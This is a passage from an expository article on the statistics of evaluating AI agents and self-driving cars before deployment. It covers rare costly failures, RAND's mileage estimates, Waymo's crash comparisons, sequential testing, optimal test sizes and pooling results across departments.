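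Good records reduce the number of tasks a test needs. If a company knows from years of data that its workers fail once in 1,000 tasks, it can skip the control group, and about 10,000 tasks with the agent are enough. But without a control group, changes in the mix of tasks or in how carefully people count failures can distort the comparison.

### One failure that outweighs the gains

An error count gives every error the same weight, but Lijo's break-even cost compares the time saved with the average cost of an extra error. A rare, very expensive error can raise that average without noticeably changing the count. For example, if there are 300 extra errors in every 10,000 claims, one fraudulent payment of $30,000 per 10,000 claims raises the average cost of an extra error from $200 to $300, above the break-even of $250.

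An agent can make fewer errors than people and still cost more. If it let through 4 ordinary errors per 100 claims instead of the workers' 5, it would save $2 per claim on errors but lose $3 per claim to the same fraud.

The retailer's test would almost certainly miss this, because the chance of seeing one such payment in the 200 claims the agent handles is 2%. Comparing total costs in dollars gives every error the right weight, but one $30,000 loss per 10,000 claims gives the cost per claim a standard deviation of $300. Detecting the average loss of $3 per claim would therefore take about 78,000 claims per group.

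If an agent gains *g* per task when nothing goes badly wrong and a disaster costs *L*, the agent breaks even when disasters happen at a rate of *g*/*L*. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is lower takes 3*L*/*g* tasks without a disaster. For the retailer, that is 3 × 30,000/1.50, or 60,000 claims. The number of tasks required grows in proportion to the worst loss.

Chou and colleagues note that rare, damaging failures can be enough to stop a launch even when average quality improves. They treat measures of such failures as guardrails, which can block a launch but do not count toward the average. They add that screenshots, user complaints and human review can reveal failures that aggregate figures miss. A single well-documented failure may show that a kind of disaster is possible long before anyone can estimate its rate.

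### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have a long public record of failures that are rare, harmful and vary in severity. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

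| What the cars have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than people's, with 80% power, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

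The figure of 275 million miles is the rule of three again: 3 / 0.0000000109. For the 11 billion, Kalra and Paddock used

*n* = λ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ₀ − λ)²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ the cars' rate. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test looks only for an improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% better, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

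Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, but suggested that answering a different question might take fewer miles. If society were willing to accept cars slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were actually better, a non-inferiority test would be suitable. With a 10% margin, for example, the formula for cars that are truly 20% better gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

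These estimates are optimistic in one respect, because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. The American rate fell 37% between 1994 and 2013, from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is a larger change than the 20% improvement the test is meant to detect.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and others for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For cars that are 90% safer than people, the formula above gives 70 million miles, but by the rule of three, even cars with a perfect record would need 275 million. An exact calculation based on death counts gives about 580 million miles for cars that are 80% safer. Over that distance, they would have an 87% chance of being involved in no more than two deaths, which is few enough to show that they are safer than people.

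In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher who had reworked the problem objected that RAND's method ignores everything known about a car before it drives. Nobody builds such a car without extensive precautions, so test miles add to existing confidence. If simulations and engineering reviews justified as much confidence as 200 million clean miles, another 75 million would be enough. It is hard to agree, however, on how many miles the earlier evidence is worth.

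### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has now covered almost exactly the distance RAND said a perfect fleet would need to drive. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same places, using counts calculated from the published reductions.

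| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious injuries, where Waymo has only 3 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

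Waymo's results became conclusive sooner for more common types of crash. After 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, found significant reductions in police-reported crashes and in crashes with any injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025) reached firm conclusions about more serious crashes only after 56.7 million miles. The rule of three explains why this took longer. Human drivers in these cities have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so even a perfect record would have to cover 14 million miles to show a lower rate.

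RAND's estimate that it would take 161 million miles to show a reduction in injuries was much too high for Waymo because it assumed a 20% reduction. For an 82% reduction from Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a little over a million miles gives about 80% power.

With so many crashes, bias is a larger source of uncertainty than chance in the estimate of injuries avoided. In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury. Chance alone could move that estimate by about 27 in either direction. But the benchmark includes an upward correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people are thought not to report to the police. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 510, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The conclusion that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes holds either way, but the number of people spared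 depends heavily on the correction.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by removing minor incidents from Waymo's record instead of adding crashes to the human one. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes self-driving companies had reported met this standard, so a comparison using the raw reports would have made the cars look far more dangerous than they are.

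### Outcomes still too rare to judge

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test its effect on deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so Waymo could come close to showing it is better only if it had no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes at least one, that of a motorcyclist who hit a turning Waymo from behind in September 2025 and landed in the path of another car.

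If that death counts and there has been no other, Waymo needs about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the national one, compared with 275 million if it does not count. Waymo's own comparisons include every crash regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does. This is consistent, but it includes crashes a better driver could not have prevented. Of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 happened when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Counting only crashes the agent caused would remove this noise, but it would require judging fault in the human crashes too.

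Waymo's cars covered roughly 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace they would reach 435 million miles in the spring of 2027 and 580 million around the end of that year, but they would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion. Waymo may therefore be able to show fairly soon that its cars prevent deaths, but only if they prevent most of them.

Several other comparisons remain inconclusive:

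- Freeway crashes are missing from the results because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways.
- Head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed number 9, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, and the difference is not significant.
- Atlanta has had no serious-injury crashes, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 2 over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.
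- Austin had a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers in the study by IIHS, which notes the small sample. If that figure rested on five crashes, its interval would run from about two-thirds fewer to more than twice as many.

Kusano found no statistically significant harm in any of 11 types of crash over 56.7 million miles. For the rarest types, this is only weak evidence that there was no harm. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 3 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment over that distance, and a test would detect a doubling only about 30% of the time.

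Small counts can also wrongly suggest harm. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, covered a report that Waymo's cars cause deaths and serious injuries at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles. The researchers have since retracted that comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. Even with perfect data, it would have been weak evidence because it was based on only 3 Waymo crashes and 16 others. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 5.

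### Checking the results every day

Every calculation so far assumes that the company looks at the results once, at the end. When an agent might be harming customers, waiting for the end is hard to justify, and most companies can see their results daily. Each additional look increases the probability of finding a significant result by chance.

If a company tests for a difference five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm for an agent with no effect is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. The chance would be 23% if the five tests used separate data, but it is lower here because each test includes all the earlier data. With daily tests for four weeks, it exceeds 25%, and a company that kept testing indefinitely would eventually get a false alarm for every agent with no effect.

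A group-sequential test fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a higher threshold at each one than a single-look test would, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole test is 5%. The table compares the thresholds, in standard errors, for two standard designs with five looks.

| | No correction | Pocock design | O'Brien–Fleming design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at look 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
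| Threshold at look 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| Threshold at look 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| Threshold at look 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Threshold at look 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest sample for 80% power, relative to a single look | | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Average sample if the effect is as large as planned | | 0.80 | 0.82 |

To detect 3 extra errors per 100 claims, the retailer needs at most about 1,300 claims per group with the Pocock design and 1,090 with O'Brien–Fleming, compared with 1,060 for a single look. When the harm is real, both designs often stop early, so on average they need fewer claims than a single look.

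The designs differ most when the harm is severe. If the agent adds 10 errors per 100, the Pocock design stops the test at the first look about 93% of the time, while O'Brien–Fleming does so only 15% of the time. Pocock therefore suits a company that fears a sudden disaster, and O'Brien–Fleming suits one that mainly wants a precise final estimate. Under either design, a test that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect, because it stops when the estimate happens to be large.

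An always-valid test lets the company look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes. Chou and colleagues list this approach, also known as anytime-valid inference, among the established tools for catching unexpected damage. It widens the confidence interval so that, over the whole life of the test, the chance that the interval ever excludes the true effect is at most 5%. In one common version, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

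√[(1 + 1/*x*) × (ln(1 + *x*) + 2 ln 20)] standard errors,

where *x* is the number of observations so far divided by a constant that the company chooses in advance. The expression is smallest when *x* is about 8, where it equals 3.03 instead of the usual 1.96. The company therefore picks the constant to make the interval narrowest at the sample size it expects to reach.

Being able to stop at any time requires a larger sample. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero at the best point, the test needs (3.03 + 0.84)²/2.8², or about 1.9 times as many observations as a test with a single look. For the retailer, that is about 2,000 claims per group. The true requirement is somewhat lower, because the interval may exclude zero earlier. A company that can commit to five weekly looks needs far fewer claims if it uses a group-sequential test, but one that might have to stop an agent at any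 hour has good reason to use the larger sample.

Correcting for repeated looks at the data matters little when the effect is very large. Waymo regularly updates its figures, which amounts to repeated looks, but the correction would hardly affect reductions of 80% based on hundreds of crashes. It could matter for a single city or a rare type of crash.

### A looser threshold for stopping

The usual threshold requires as much evidence of harm as of benefit, although a false alarm and a missed harm rarely do equal damage. A company that wrongly stops a harmless agent loses the agent's gains until it tries again, whereas missing real harm leaves customers exposed to it, and some will not come back. The argument for a looser threshold is that a company should act on weaker evidence of harm when wrongly stopping the agent would do less damage than leaving a harmful one running.

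Suppose the retailer stops the agent when the increase in errors is at least 1.28 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96. An agent that adds no errors would then be stopped by chance in 10% of tests instead of 2.5%. The chance of detecting 3 extra errors per 100 in the test of 400 claims rises from 23% to about 47%, and 80% power requires about 610 claims per group instead of 1,060.

Lijo finds a similar asymmetry in checking drafts. In the example where searching for errors takes 5 minutes, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per draft, including the harm from missed errors. A worker who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses about 7 minutes by checking too much.

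The objection to a looser threshold is that it produces many more false alarms. If 10 of every 100 agents a company tests cause 3 extra errors per 100 claims and the rest cause none, about half of the alarms are false at the usual threshold and about two-thirds at the looser one. A company that watches 20 independent guardrails will see at least one false alarm in 88% of tests of a harmless agent at the looser threshold, compared with 40% at the usual one. Staff who see an alarm in almost every test will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Looking at the results five times without a correction raises the chance of a false alarm on a single measure at the looser threshold from 10% to more than 20%.

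Stopping a good agent can itself do harm. Kalra and Paddock warn that failing to recognize a safer car would delay its introduction and leave people exposed to the risks of human drivers. In a milder example, the retailer's agent causes 3 extra errors per 100 claims but is still worth $1.50 per claim, so the looser threshold doubles the chance of rejecting an agent that the retailer should keep. This happens because the test compares the errors with zero. An alarm that goes off only when the evidence points to more than 3.75 extra errors per 100 claims can use a loose threshold without penalizing agents that cause some errors but save more than the errors cost.

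## Deciding whether to deploy when evidence is weak

Most organizations cannot reach the sample sizes that conventional tests require, even after reducing the noise in their data, but they still have to decide whether to use an agent. Postponing the decision means keeping the old way of working, which may cost more than using the agent.

Some experts think a company should wait for a test with adequate power before deciding whether to deploy an agent. Others think it should choose whichever option has the better expected result, so even a small test can be worth running and acting on.

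### The argument for waiting

Weak tests exaggerate the effects they detect, and Kohavi and colleagues argue that exaggerated claims are hard to correct later. In 2010, researchers who had tested 42 students reported that holding a confident posture for a minute raised testosterone and tolerance for risk. A larger experiment failed to reproduce the result in 2015, and the lead author rejected it a year later. People were still playing a talk about it about 5,700 times a day in 2025. A company that rolls out an agent after a lucky pilot similarly risks continuing to believe an exaggerated result if nobody tests the agent again.

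Kohavi and colleagues also asked practitioners to predict the effect of rounded buttons while two of their tests were still running. The 87 who had worked on more than ten tests predicted an average gain of 0.87%, with a median of 0.1%. Compared with these predictions, the 55% in the earlier marketing study looked wrong from the start. Similarly, when a test of rounded corners on Wikipedia's donation box showed a 15% fall, staff at the foundation that funds the site thought the result implausible. An outside statistician found a bug in how the software assigned users or recorded their data.

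Advocates of waiting also use prior beliefs, both to choose the size of a test and to recognize results that are too extreme to be true. But waiting doesn't help a company whose tests can never reach adequate power. It must either look for a larger effect to test or decide without a conclusive result.

### The test size that earns the most

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, calculate the test size that maximizes a company's total profit from a fixed number *N* of tasks or customers. The company gives *n* of them to each of two options, then uses the option with the better average for the remaining *N* − 2*n*. A larger test makes the right choice more likely, but it puts more tasks on the worse option and leaves fewer to benefit from the choice.

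Let *s* be the standard deviation of the result of a single task. Before the test, the company treats each option's true average as a draw from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. Compared with choosing at random, the expected gain is

(*N* − 2*n*) × σ² / √(π(σ² + *s*²/*n*)).

This is highest when 4σ²*n*² + 6*s*²*n* = *s*²*N*, so the best size for each group is

*n* = √[(*N*/4)(*s*/σ)² + (¾(*s*/σ)²)²] − ¾(*s*/σ)².

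The sample size a conventional test needs grows with the square of the noise and does not depend on *N*, while Feit and Berman's sample size grows at most in proportion to the noise and to the square root of *N*.

Suppose a chain of bicycle shops handles 50,000 warranty claims a year and wants to know whether a support agent lowers the full cost of a claim, including workers' time, fees and errors. Because a few claims lead to a $200 error, the cost per claim has a standard deviation of about $50. The chain thinks the agent is as likely to raise costs as to lower them, and sets σ at $3, which means that the difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of $4.24. Then *s*/σ is 16.7, and the formula gives

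*n* = √(3,472,000 + 43,000) − 208 ≈ 1,667 claims per group.

| Claims per group | Expected saving over the year, compared with choosing at random | Chance of choosing the more expensive method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $54,000 | 28% |
| 1,667 | $73,000 | 12% |
| 17,400 | $25,000 | 4% |
| Perfect knowledge without a test | $85,000 | 0% |

The conventional test, with 17,400 claims per group, has 80% power to detect a saving of $1.50 per claim. It is the most accurate, but it uses 70% of the year's claims before the chain can act on the result. Even a test with 200 claims per group would earn the chain more.

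The rule for acting on a test's result matters as much as the test's size. Suppose the agent truly saves $1.50 per claim. With 1,667 claims per group, the estimated saving has a standard error of $1.73. The agent comes out cheaper in 81% of such tests, but the saving is statistically significant in only 14%, so a chain that required significance would usually reject a useful agent. Feit and Berman point out that a false alarm costs nothing if the two options are equally good and switching is free, while a missed gain always costs money.

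They also applied the formula to past marketing tests. From 2,101 website tests, they estimated that click rates average 68%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a page that expects 100,000 visitors, the best test has 2,284 visitors per group, compared with 18,468 for a conventional test designed to detect a 2% improvement. The smaller test chooses the worse page 10% of the time but brings in 476 more clicks overall. A multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that keeps shifting visitors toward the page that is doing better, would add another 136 clicks.

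A company that already expects one option to do better should test it on the larger group. For a retailer whose catalogs had usually raised sales, Feit and Berman recommend mailing the next one to 1,884 customers and withholding it from 588. Likewise, a company with good reason to expect a gain from its agent can keep a small control group.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with many possible uses for agents also has to decide how to divide its tasks among those uses. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the answer depends on how common very large effects are. A distribution has fat tails if extreme values are much more common than a bell curve predicts. If the share of ideas with an effect larger than δ falls in proportion to 1/δ^α, a smaller α means fatter tails.

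If a firm adopts only ideas whose estimates are many standard errors above zero, a test with *n* users finds effects above a threshold proportional to 1/√*n*. Adding up the value of all ideas above that threshold gives a total proportional to

*n*^((α−1)/2).

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so doubling the size of a test less than doubles its value. Two small tests of different ideas are then worth more than one test twice as large. Doubling a small test multiplies its value by about 1.05 when α is 1.15 and by 2.8 when α is 4.

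Suppose a company has 50 possible uses for an agent and 20,000 tasks for testing. One use would save $20 per task and the others nothing, and results have a standard deviation of $50. If the company tests every use on 400 tasks and adopts those with a measured saving above $15, it finds the good one 84% of the time and adopts at least one useless one about 6% of the time. If it instead tests two uses on 10,000 tasks each, its estimates are more precise, but it has only a 4% chance of testing the good one.

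A 2018 draft of the paper, *A/B Testing*, analyzes 1,466 experiments at Bing that averaged 19 million users each. Most ideas barely changed the main outcome, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, but the best one raised it by 1.5%, about 24 times the standard deviation of the measured effects. The team estimated α at 1.15 and calculated that a test with 1 million users would be worth 75% as much as one with 20 million. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article that quotes a later version, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains, and testing 20% more ideas on the same users would raise the total gain by 17%.

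This evidence supports running many small tests at Bing, where even a small test has a million users. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending the result to smaller or newer products. They also estimated α at about 4 for two measures of long-run engagement, which favors large tests. Engineers at Bing consider those measures more important, as would a company that wants to know an agent's value over years.

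### Objections to acting on small tests

Deployment may be expensive or hard to reverse. If the chain must pay $50,000 to connect the agent to its systems, that is $1.07 for each of the 46,667 claims left after the test. Given the chain's prior beliefs, its best estimate of the saving is 86% of the measured one, so the test must show a saving of at least $1.25 per claim to justify deployment. If the chain also dismisses its claims staff and cannot rehire them for five years, the decision covers 250,000 claims and the best test has about 3,960 claims per group. Waiting for the power of the conventional test would then lose only 9% of the best plan's expected gain.

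Even a small cost of deployment can justify a stricter threshold than the usual one. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a model with fat tails close to Bing's. If launching is free, the firm should launch any idea whose estimate is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. The threshold rises to 2.39 if launching costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, and to 3.61 if it costs five times that. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) also found that the usual 5% significance level was far from optimal for launch decisions in Amazon's supply chain, and recommended setting the level from data. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defends significance testing against calls to replace it with decision theory, but also explains how to choose the threshold that minimizes expected cost, so the dispute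 is partly about where to set the threshold.

A calculation of the company's profit ignores harms to people outside it. Suppose half of the agent's 3 extra errors per 100 claims are wrongful refusals, and each refused customer pays $150 for a repair that the warranty covered. Customers then lose $2.25 per claim, more than the $1.50 the company gains. Counting customers' losses in the outcome would fix this, but a company has little incentive to do so. Small tests also usually miss rare disasters, such as the $30,000 fraud, and so make the agent look better than it is. Feit and Berman recommend other methods for risk-averse companies and for cases where a bad deployment is very harmful, as in medicine.

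Vendors choose which results to publish. Suppose an agent has no effect on sales, and its vendor runs 20 pilots, each with a standard error of 10% of sales. On average, the best pilot will show a gain of about 19%. A buyer who sees only that pilot and follows the rule of choosing the winner will buy the agent. Teams inside a company can also have an incentive to run many imprecise tests. If a team's bonus depends on the gains it measures, these tests will tend to earn it more than a few precise ones, because luck inflates the best results. Basing the bonus on estimates that the company has adjusted for luck would weaken this incentive.

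The result also depends on prior beliefs, though they affect the best test size less than they affect how confident a company can be in its choice. If σ is really $1 instead of $3, the chain's best test has about 4,000 claims per group, but the test with 1,667 per group still yields 90% as much. However, the chance of choosing the more expensive method after that smaller test rises from 12% to 28%.

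Feit and Berman's display ad example shows how a questionable assumption can make a small test look reliable. Their data, from five of the experiments that Lewis and Rao analyzed, did not include the effects of the ads. Feit and Berman therefore assumed that average sales with and without ads vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $4.40, which is how much sales varied between campaigns. This implies that ads typically change sales by about $6 per person, when average sales are only $10. Under that assumption, a test with 11,391 people per group leads to the wrong choice only 6.9% of the time. If the effect of ads instead has a standard deviation of 35 cents, the same formula gives a test size of about 116,000 people per group, and the advertiser still chooses wrongly 28% of the time.

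A company that doesn't trust its prior can use a method that doesn't require one. *When is statistical evidence strong enough* (2026) introduces the "A-value", the highest cost at which collecting more data is still worthwhile. In this method, each decision rule is scored by its worst average loss over all possible true effects. For a given precision, the A-value rises as the evidence gets weaker.

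### Pooling weak tests from several departments

A company that tests an agent in several departments can use the results from each to improve the estimates for the others. A hierarchical model assumes that the departments' true effects vary around a common average, with a standard deviation of τ. It estimates that average from all the tests and then pulls each department's result toward it. The noisier the result, the stronger the pull:

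pooled estimate = average + [τ²/(τ² + SE²)] × (measured effect − average).

Suppose the company tests the agent in its claims, billing and purchasing departments. Task times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and earlier software projects suggest that τ, the standard deviation of the true time savings across departments, is about 4 minutes. Weighting each department's estimated savings by 1/(τ² + SE²), where SE is the estimate's standard error, gives an average of 3.5 minutes saved per task.

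| | Claims | Billing | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per group | 200 | 450 | 28 |
| Measured saving, in minutes | 9 | 3 | −12 |
| Standard error | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight on the department's own result | 64% | 80% | 20% |
| Pooled estimate of the saving | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the saving exceeds 3 minutes | 94% | 52% | 28% |

At 50 cents a minute, the agent's $1.50 fee is worth 3 minutes of a worker's time. If errors are unaffected, the company should use the agent in claims, while the decision in billing is about evenly balanced. In purchasing, the measured loss of 12 minutes is mostly noise, but the pooled estimate is still below the fee. More testing would be most informative in purchasing because it had only 28 tasks per group.

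These decisions depend on τ, which three departments are too few to estimate well. If τ is 1 minute, the pooled savings are between 3.9 and 4.7 minutes, and the agent pays for itself everywhere. If τ is 10 minutes, it pays for itself only in claims. The company should take τ from a longer record of past tests and check whether a reasonable change in τ would reverse the decision. Pooling also assumes that, before the tests, nobody had reason to expect a different effect in one department. If purchasing consists mostly of phone negotiations that the agent cannot handle, the purchasing estimate should not move toward the others.

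The formula assumes that true effects follow a bell curve, so it shrinks large and small deviations in the same proportion. Azevedo and colleagues show that when true effects have fat tails, meaning extreme values are more common than a bell curve predicts, a company should shrink small estimates aggressively and outliers very little, because an outlier is more likely to reflect a real effect than chance. Applying the simple formula to a department with an unusually large result could hide the company's best use of the agent.

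A company with many past tests can check which launch rule works best on its own data. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) describes a method that randomly divides the data from each test into two parts. One part determines which changes each rule would launch, and the other measures how those changes performed. Because the noise in the two parts is independent, selecting changes that did well by luck in the first part does not inflate a rule's measured performance.

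### From simulation to pilot to long holdout

Chou and colleagues, whose 2026 roundtable included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix, describe an "evidence ladder" for combining cheap and expensive evidence:

1. Simulations and tests on past data screen ideas.
2. Pilots and online experiments assess the promising ones.
3. Long-term holdout groups measure the combined effect of what the company has launched.

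They add that not every decision needs every step. A company could adopt an agent that sorts internal mail after testing it only on past mail, since mistakes would do little harm and be easy to undo. An agent that refuses warranty claims should go through all three steps.

The participants broadly agreed that the quality of evidence needed depends on its use. A simulation used to screen ideas only has to separate promising ones from poor ones, but one used to support a launch has to estimate the size of the benefits and harms. Chou and colleagues recommend checking a screening model by running live tests on a random sample of the ideas it rejects. Bing's experience suggests that this is worthwhile. In the part of Bing where Azevedo and colleagues had the most detailed information, offline tests eliminated about 20% of ideas. In a preliminary analysis, these tests predicted live results poorly,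 so the eliminated ideas may have been as good as the others.

The roundtable participants disagreed about whether simulated evidence can replace live experiments. The case for simulation is strongest when live data are scarce, slow, expensive or risky to collect, as they are for most small companies that want to test an agent. But a biased simulation is also more harmful in these conditions, because the company has little real data to correct it. Simulation makes testing self-driving cars less dangerous, for example, but leaving out a rare situation can be catastrophic. Chou and colleagues suggest that before running a live test, a company should ask which results would change its decision. If the chain would keep its agent whatever a 400-claim pilot showed, the pilot is not worth running.

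Participants agreed that companies should record what they tested and why, including inconclusive and abandoned ideas, because otherwise the archive would contain mostly successes. They disagreed about how much detail to require. Some wanted teams to write down hypotheses and expected mechanisms before each test, while others thought this would produce careless answers and false precision. For a company that relies on small tests, complete records are the best source for σ and τ.
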